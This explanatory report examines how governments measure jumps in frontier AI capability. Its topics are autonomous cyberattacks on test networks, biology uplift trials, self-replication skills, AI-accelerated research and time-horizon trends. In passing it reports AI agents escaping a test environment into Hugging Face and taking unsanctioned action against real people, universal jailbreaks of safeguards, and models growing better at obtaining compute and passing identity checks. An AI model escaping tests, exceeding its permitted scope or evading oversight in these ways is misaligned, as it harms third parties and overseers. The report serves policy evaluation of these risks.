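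The security company Irregular had already compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and found a less dramatic difference. It tested both on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite". On another of Irregular's test suites, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

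On most of these measures, the newer model scored two to three times as high as the older one, whereas on Zero Energy the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did. Much of this contrast probably comes from the tests. A range with a single final goal records every incomplete attack as a failure, however far it got, so it can make a large but gradual improvement look all-or-nothing. Irregular's difficulty labels are also only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Together, the two sets of results support a big advance between July and September, but not the idea that GPT-5.6 Sol had no relevant skill.

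There was little time to act on the result before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model mid-month, and AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI already classed both Astra models at the critical cyber level of its safety framework, so the public and other governments learned more from the test than OpenAI did.

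### The caveats, and "a floor, not a ceiling"

AISI published many reasons for caution. The most important is that nobody was monitoring the network. Protective software was running, but there was no security team or AI system to investigate an alarm or cut the model off. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a competent team plenty of time to respond, but an attacker may go undisturbed for that long if nobody is watching.

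The goal was also narrow. A run counted as a success if the model recovered one administrator's password record. The model did not have to find and remove valuable data, stay hidden or do any damage. AISI said the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

AISI had meant the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach the protected systems inside. The misconfigured router, which AISI's own review had missed, let them skip that stage, so the result can't show that either model could get in from outside. The fault matters less for the comparison with the earlier ranges, which also started the model inside the network. AISI plans to fix the router and to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

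Other conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company network. The Windows protection was off, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, so in November they were at least two months behind. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI called unusual because most organisations now use cloud services. It is hard to say whether the lack of cloud services helped or hurt the models. The network also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most companies, both of which attackers commonly exploit.

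AISI ran every test without internet access, so the models could not look anything up or download tools, which probably lowered their scores. AISI had good reason for the restriction. Earlier in 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Despite the caveats, AISI called its findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling". Two good arguments support this. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs has reached the top of the test, so the test cannot measure how much more it could do. AISI also had not given the models all the help an attacker might, such as a human guide.

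But the phrase is accurate only about what the models can do under the test's conditions. They solved Zero Energy as AISI built it, but nobody knows whether they can solve it with the router fixed, and a lower score on the corrected version is quite possible. The phrase is even more misleading as a prediction about real attacks. A minister who hears "floor" could easily miss that the success rate could be far below 100% for an attacker using the public version of the model, which refuses to help, against a company with a security team and current updates.

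Mathur quotes AISI researchers making much the same distinction. They said that important barriers remained between ability in a controlled test and effective use by a real adversary. An attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, get into the target network, and avoid or act faster than its defenders.

### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title is stronger than anything AISI had said about Mythos Preview in April. The post itself is more careful, with some claims that go beyond the test results and others that are more cautious.

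Haigh went beyond the test when he claimed that the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks. According to KBY Technologies, he was thinking particularly of organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. This is the key premise in his argument, because a model that can break into a network that follows much of the official advice should find an easier one among the thousands of companies that ignore it.

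The argument is good as long as it is limited to "some networks". It depends on some companies being easier targets, not on the simulation resembling a typical company. The router is still a problem for the argument because real attackers have to get inside the network first. But criminals already get into badly protected networks without AI, so it would be odd to rely on the difficulty of getting in to stop them.

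Haigh said that defenders would probably be able to detect attacks of this kind, which only helps if they respond in time. He therefore advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, install updates within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, and be able to isolate and restore compromised systems. He said they should also replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, update or monitor, and assume in the meantime that attackers may already be inside them. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. Like the German agency's warning in April, the advice is sound even if the evidence behind it has faults.

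Haigh's forecast about open-weight models is less secure. He said that they would likely reach ability comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI's work suggested that they trail the frontier by four to six months. His forecast is consistent with that lag, since six months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release is May 2027. But when AISI published an earlier estimate of the lag, it warned that the figure could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the Astra models are also an unusually large advance, as the NCSC believes, a lag measured over more ordinary advances is a poor guide to how soon open-weight models will match them.

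### The practitioners' objection

In April and May, many people who work in security thought the fears about Mythos Preview were overstated. Some called the fears marketing, but a more useful objection accepted that the model was good and disputed the conclusions drawn from that. On this view, AISI had shown that the model could take over a small network full of planted flaws when it was given access and nobody was defending. These critics argued that real networks are harder, and that a company that followed ordinary security advice had little new to fear.

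XBOW, a security company that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, supplied some of the best evidence both for and against a capability jump. Ten of its experts tested Mythos Preview, The Decoder reports. They called it "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. It also found flaws in a protected part of the Chromium browser where earlier models had produced only false alarms.

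Testing also revealed limits that a capture-the-flag score would not show. Mythos Preview was best at reading code, but many real weaknesses come from how a system is set up or how individually secure parts interact. Removing its access to a running system hurt its results more than removing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. It was weaker on tasks that needed judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. It was also expensive, and XBOW thought that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time would often produce equal or better results for less money. If so, attackers already had access to much of the capability that people feared from Mythos Preview.

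The December result answers a large part of this objection, though for later models. Two models got through Zero Energy every time, even though it had no planted route and much stronger protections, so AI's success is no longer limited to weak networks with a planted route. The argument about cost is also much weaker, because $168 is trivial compared with what a criminal could make from a successful attack. The idea that an older model could do just as well with more time looks weaker too, at least for this kind of problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

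What happened in December does not show that the critics were wrong about Mythos Preview, because AISI's results for that model still come only from easy, undefended ranges. People could have been too alarmed about that model in April but right about where the technology was going. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of the model's dangerous abilities, made a similar argument in May. He said that within a year Mythos would probably look "quite dumb" beside newer models, and that the point was to prepare for those.

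The part of the objection about defenders still holds. Practitioners have always said that it takes a good security team to stop a capable intruder, and neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had one. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has stronger protections than the earlier ranges, but nobody responds when an alarm goes off. Until AISI runs a test in which someone responds, practitioners can reasonably say that the hardest part of a real attack is untested.

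## Testing biological, chemical and self-improvement capabilities

Zero Energy had faults, but it let models carry out a complete attack without harming anyone. Biology has no equivalent test, because testers can't have someone make a dangerous virus with a model's help, and no computer simulation reproduces everything that can go wrong in a laboratory. Governments therefore test what comes before the harm, such as what a model knows, how sound its advice is, and how much better people do with its help. A model can improve a lot on any of these measures without becoming much more dangerous, so a capability jump is harder to establish in biology than in cyber security.

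### Scores against human experts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. They cover general knowledge, laboratory techniques and experimental design. AISI reports that experts with doctorates or similar experience averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022 models did about 40% worse than the experts in biology. They overtook the experts in early 2024 and did up to 60% better by 2025. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so the best model got about 61% of the biology marks (1.6 × 38%).

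No model had outscored the experts before, but it is hard to say what changed when one did. The expert average is a convenient reference point, and passing it does not suddenly make a model useful to someone making a weapon. A broad set of questions probably also favours models, which are trained on text from many fields, over specialists, who know their own field best.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring what a would-be attacker lacks. Experiments often fail for reasons the published method does not mention, and an unsupervised beginner may get stuck. The AI Security Institute found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping with such problems. The person doing the experiment would still have to notice what had gone wrong, describe it correctly and carry out the advice.

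AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI had some of them tested in a laboratory, a valuable check because AI graders might reward instructions that only look right. On a related design task, models could find the pieces they needed but struggled to put together a complete design.

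AISI does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse. This is sensible, but outside biologists therefore can't judge whether the tasks cover the hardest parts of making a weapon. AISI could describe Zero Energy's layout and protections in public, and security experts could then argue about how realistic they were.

Governments can also have specialists question a model. A specialist can follow up a vague answer, or notice that a plausible plan would fail for a reason an answer key would not cover. But the result depends on who the specialists are and how long they spend, so it is hard to compare with a different panel's result on an earlier model. Expert probing is therefore a good way to find a worrying ability, but it can't easily show that a model's abilities depart from the earlier trend.

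Specialists also try to get past a model's safeguards. AISI found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took them 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, these included "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Because safeguards can improve, a new model can know more than the last one while giving less help to a criminal. Ministers who see only the knowledge scores may think the practical danger has risen when it has fallen.

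### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

An uplift trial directly measures whether people do better with a model. In one AISI study, non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as almost five times more likely, but odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with a model, which is 2.7 times as high.

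That study covered writing instructions but not carrying them out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, do hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

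Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. No task involved a dangerous virus. Staff taught the participants safety but not the techniques, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The trial therefore found no significant benefit on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, but the number of people who completed the sequence differed by only one between the groups.

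Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. They later calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that there was no benefit, even for the models it tested.

The participants' partial progress suggests that the models helped somewhat. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did it about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

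The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished.

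The models' mistakes limited how much they could help. On the task that needed the most specialised analysis, they often gave wrong answers that novices would have found hard to spot. The participants were also partly responsible, since 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Even a newer model that makes far fewer mistakes might be a poor substitute for a demonstration.

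These results do not show whether later models were a capability jump. Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not. To detect a jump from one model to the next, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models and similar participants. The upper limit of 2.62 does not rule out a jump either, because it applies to average novices using models from mid-2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial. The researchers warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

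The trial also left out people with some training, who may gain more from a model because they can spot its errors and ask better questions. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both, and the trial did not measure how much a model would help with that.

Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which some novices completed the core sequence with only the internet. To show uplift, AISI would need to measure how much more often people succeed with a model than with the internet alone.

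Such trials are also slow. This one took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published it almost six months after it ended. A government with only days or weeks to judge a new model before its release can't run one. It has to rely on knowledge tests and expert probing, and use trials of older models to learn how far to trust those quicker methods. On this evidence, the quicker methods overstate what a novice can do.

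### The component skills of self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be difficult to switch off. Letting a model spread across the real internet would cause the harm that testers want to prevent, so AISI tests simplified versions of the skills involved. These skills include obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI. Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in mid-2025.

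That is a very large rise in two years, but it is a rise in success at the individual parts of replication, and a model has to complete all of them, as in a long cyberattack. If replication had five separate parts and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, with one try at each, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. Real companies can also investigate a suspicious customer and close the account. AISI thought real-world replication was unlikely at the time and had seen no model attempt it spontaneously.

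AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its findings may not hold for the models of late 2026. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face without being asked to. That makes the behaviour of models up to 2025 less reassuring, although escaping from a test is different from setting up a copy that can survive on its own.

### When models help to build their successors

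Self-improvement is hard to test for a different reason. A government would have to compare a developer's progress using AI with the progress the same developer would have made without it, which nobody can observe. Only a frontier developer has the staff and computers to attempt a realistic experiment.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave their judgement anyway in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster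 than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read out this main conclusion and used the letter to call for an international agreement.

Inc. Russia reports that the directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on information from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. It also reports that in August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, but Anthropic had no case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

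The average OpenAI researcher was overseeing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

These figures show a rapid change in how the companies work, but they measure the companies' use of AI better than their gains from it. An agent can spend hours on an experiment that produces nothing useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own results are uneven. Working without help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models.

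The directors' argument holds even if AI does only part of the research. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other models do some of the checking, and mistakes those models miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about an advance long after it has begun to speed up research.

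The directors also said progress might be slower because computing power and new training data could run short, and because models still can't interpret ambiguous research results on their own. They acknowledged that they didn't know when or by how much development would speed up, and that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to check one developer's progress from outside. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

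The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly anything had changed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

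Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR had good reason to treat this figure cautiously. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. The 12-fold figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it has similar weaknesses. Even if it were accurate, Anthropic might not progress 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power.

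Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the full version. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The company's reason is plausible, but the redactions leave Parliament to take the conclusion largely on trust.

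The letter to Burnham is therefore a different kind of evidence from a test result like Zero Energy. Someone with the same model and network can repeat the Zero Energy test, and a fault in the network changes what the result means in a specific way. In the letter, the directors used test results, company figures and other people's research to predict something that had not happened. Two experts could accept all of that evidence and still disagree about the prediction. The prediction also has no date or probability, so it would be difficult to show later that the directors had been wrong.

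Ignoring the letter for that reason would be a mistake, because full recursive self-improvement might already be under way by the time anyone could test for it. "Highly uncertain" also does not mean that the danger is probably exaggerated. AISI's forecast about Zero Energy underestimated progress, though it concerned a much narrower question.

The directors' statement about safety is easier to defend. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is a claim about current research, and a developer that disagrees can respond by producing the evidence. AISI also plans to publish draft voluntary standards, including one on how transparent developers should be about automated research. If companies reported the same measures in the same way, AISI could track them over time and compare developers, which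 it can't do properly with figures that each company chooses for itself.

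## Telling a jump from a fast trend

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he drew on AISI research into how quickly models improve. AISI had found that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later in under five. A government can compare a new model with this kind of trend. If the trend is steep, a model can be far better than its predecessor and still be roughly on trend.

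### How testers estimate a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method. AISI has a suite of self-contained tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. To give each task a human completion time, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole suite and works out how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops to the chosen level.

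METR developed this approach for software tasks. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the time humans need for each task. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Choosing a different success rate can change the horizon a lot. If a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, because the odds are 4 to 1 at 80% and 1 to 1 at 50%. Two institutes could then report horizons of four hours and one hour for the same model while agreeing about its performance.

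AISI mainly uses an 80% success rate. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite. Human time is only a rough guide to difficulty, because models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly and do well on some that take people a long time.

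Estimates of how long people take are least certain for the longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few people have done them under timed conditions. If the true times for long tasks were half of what AISI assumed, the estimated horizons of the strongest models would be about twice their true value, an error as large as several months of real progress.

### From horizons to a doubling time

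To find a doubling time, an analyst plots the horizon of each record-setting model against its release date, with horizons on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the number of doublings per month, and one divided by that number is the doubling time. If the best horizon rose from 10 to 40 minutes in 16 months, it doubled twice, so the doubling time was eight months.

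In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that figure with the trends report in December. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, using the 80% horizon and models since late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

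Because the trend line rests on only a few models, AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is good evidence that no single model produced the trend. The range does not capture all the uncertainty, however, because every model took the same tasks, and a mistake in the human completion times would affect all the calculations in the same way.

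The estimated trend also depends on the period an analyst chooses. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method to measure offensive cyber skills and tested its tasks with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Starting in 2024 leaves out earlier years of slower progress, so the estimate reflects recent conditions, but it also relies on fewer models, each of which affects the result more.

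METR's software results provide a partial check on AISI's cyber trend. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR uses different and broader tasks, so its results make it less likely that AISI's trend comes from a quirk of the cyber suite. The two studies are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models, and developers improved those models' coding and hacking abilities together.

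### How far ahead of the trend

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends in AISI's tests. Assessors express such a lead in months by taking the time the old trend would have needed for the same improvement and subtracting the time that actually passed.

A model released two months after the previous record-holder might have a horizon four times as long, which is two doublings. If the horizon normally doubles every 4.7 months, two doublings would take 9.4 months, so the model is 7.4 months ahead of the trend. If it normally doubles every eight months, they would take 16 months, so the same model is 14 months ahead.

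| Baseline | Doubling time | Lead of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 7.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 9.4 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 17.6 months |

The same model can therefore be described as a 14-month jump or a 7-month jump, depending on the trend used for comparison. In April 2026, AISI's 4.7-month estimate was still internal, and the British government's published figure was eight months. An outsider who compared Mythos Preview with the published trend would have overstated the jump, because part of the gap came from an acceleration that AISI had already seen in earlier models.

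The most sensible baseline is usually the latest trend estimate made before the new model arrived. An older estimate makes the jump look larger by counting earlier progress as part of it. If the estimate includes the new model, the model's own result pulls the trend line towards it and makes the jump look smaller.

Even with the right baseline, assessors need results from later models to tell what kind of break they have seen. Mythos Preview might have been a lone outlier, part of a faster trend, or a one-off gain after which progress continued at the old rate from a higher level. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and was also well above the earlier trend line, which counts against a lone outlier but doesn't show whether the gain was one-off or progress had sped up. AISI said in May that it was "too early to tell".

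That was a fair judgement, because one more model would have done little to show whether the trend had sped up. If the best horizon went back to doubling every 4.7 months after the jump, it would be about 2.4 times as long six months later. If the doubling time had fallen to three months, it would be four times as long. An evaluator whose estimates may be off by a factor of two can't reliably tell from a single model which of these has happened. Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to find an earlier acceleration in a broad index of AI capabilities, which it dates to April 2024.

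AISI still had not published a new doubling time by early December. On 1 December, ITPro was citing the same two estimates, along with AISI's statement that the strongest models since February were improving even faster. In May, AISI had not been sure that there was a lasting acceleration, but in a statement made with the Zero Energy results, quoted by The Straits Times, it said there was "currently no evidence" that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down".

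AISI had some grounds for the change. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI's explanation that cyber capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after a model first finished The Last Ones, so the spring results were not a brief exception. But AISI has not given a human completion time for Zero Energy, so the result can't be plotted on the time-horizon chart or used to calculate a new doubling time. The lack of evidence for a slowdown is also weak grounds for reassurance or alarm about the trend's direction, because a range that the best models always solve could not reveal a slowdown.

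### When a test runs out of hard tasks

An evaluator finds a model's horizon by seeing where the model begins to fail. If it rarely fails, even the longest tasks are too easy, and the evaluator has to guess where its success rate would drop. AISI, whose longest task takes people about 12 hours, had this problem in the spring. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

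Six tasks are too few to show where a model's limit lies. If Mythos Preview could solve only 61% of all possible eight-hour tasks, it would still have about a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. So even a perfect result does not firmly establish an 80% success rate on tasks of that length, and it puts no upper limit on the model's ability. Running the same six tasks again wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty is about the tasks AISI doesn't have.

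AISI keeps the token limit partly because, without it, models succeed so often that a horizon is impossible to calculate. But the limit makes the horizons understate what models can do with a normal token budget. AISI says recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. If so, the limit holds back the newest models most, and the published doubling times may understate how fast capability is growing.

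METR had the same difficulty with software tasks. In May 2026 it estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends well below 16 hours, so "at least" does not mean a guaranteed minimum. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can tell that the model is near or beyond the limit of what those tasks can measure, but not how far beyond.

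This interval is too wide for a government to tell whether Mythos Preview was a large jump, ordinary progress or no progress at all. The top, 55 hours, is about 6.5 times the bottom, 8.5 hours. That is 2.7 doublings, or more than 11 months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview was announced, was about 12 hours. A horizon of 16 hours would put Mythos Preview almost exactly on the trend. At 55 hours it would be about seven months ahead of the trend, and at 8.5 hours it would be worse than Opus 4.6.

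When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This small change is poor evidence against a jump in software engineering, because METR's tasks could not have measured a very large advance. The model may still have been a jump in hacking but not in software engineering.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Tests with a single final goal, by contrast, can make steady improvement look like a jump. An example is the earlier simple model of a 32-step attack, in which the steps are independent and the first failure ends the attempt.

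| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Average attempts per complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29 |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 5 |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 2 |

A tester who counted steps would see a much more even rise than one who counted only finished attacks.

In this simple model, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the time horizon, which is the length of attack an AI model can finish at a given success rate. If the time horizon doubled steadily every 4.7 months, the failure rate would fall from 10% to 5% in the first 4.7 months and to 2.5% in the next 4.7. The chance of finishing all 32 steps would rise from 3% to 19% to 44% in less than ten months, with no break in the trend.

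AISI's April results fit this account quite well. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. In the simple model, those averages correspond to failure rates of about 4.7% and 2.4% per step, and to finishing about 22% and 46% of attempts. They actually finished 0 of 10 and 3 of 10, which is lower than the simple model predicts but within the range of chance. On this reading, the first complete takeover of the network required only a halving of the failure rate. At the February rate of progress, that would have taken between four and five months, but it took two. Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but by much less than a first-ever takeover would suggest.

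The simple model predicts that Mythos Preview's seven failed runs would average about 13 steps, but they averaged about 18. Mythos Preview probably got stuck at a few particularly hard steps, which makes the exact number of months doubtful. A range with one very hard step can also produce a sudden change, because a model that learns to get past that step may already be able to do the rest.

Machine-learning researchers had already argued about the same problem. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. Small versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, while larger ones did it far better than chance. If such changes were common, nobody could reliably predict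 a large model's abilities by testing smaller ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An addition problem usually earned a mark only if every digit was right, so accuracy depended on the per-digit success rate multiplied by itself, as in the 32-step attack. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. By using more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero occasionally succeeded. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

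This was a strong criticism of the evidence, but the paper neither showed nor claimed that sudden changes never happen. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains. A smooth measure found afterwards is also less useful than one chosen beforehand, because a government has to know in advance which partial score will predict the dangerous ability.

A sudden change in attack success can matter to a defender even if the model's reliability rose smoothly, because an attacker who completes 30 of 32 steps may have stolen nothing. How sudden the change feels depends on whether the attacker can try again. If the attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, the 90% model will succeed after 29 attempts on average. The better model then reduces the number of attempts needed but does not make a new attack possible. If the first failed attempt alerts a security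 team, the attacker's chance of success rises from 3% to 52% with the better model. Well-defended organisations may therefore experience the more abrupt change, although they start from a safer position.

The simple model fits the Zero Energy results less well. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 completed runs, so its true success rate was probably at least 76%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, never solved it. Suppose Sol's true success rate was 25%. To reach 76%, the failure rate per step would have to fall to a fifth, which would take about 11 months at the February rate.

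The same calculation gives a smaller lead on CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's test suites, where the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. That implies a failure rate about 2.5 times lower, or roughly six months of progress in two months. The comparison is rough because an average over several scenarios does not behave exactly like repeated runs of one. Still, both results put Astra ahead of a 4.7-month trend and suggest that all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the contrast on Zero Energy. A single obstacle that Sol could not get past might explain much of the rest.

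### Small samples and several kinds of test

Mythos Preview completed the full attack on The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of ten, a difference that could be luck. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would go to the same model about 21% of the time by chance, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

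The models may still differ, because ten attempts are too few to reliably show a difference of this size. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If AISI had made 20 attempts with each model and seen six successes and none, the probability of a difference at least that large between equally capable models would have been about 2%. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, so more attempts would cost money, but the expense is small compared with the harm of a wrong national warning.

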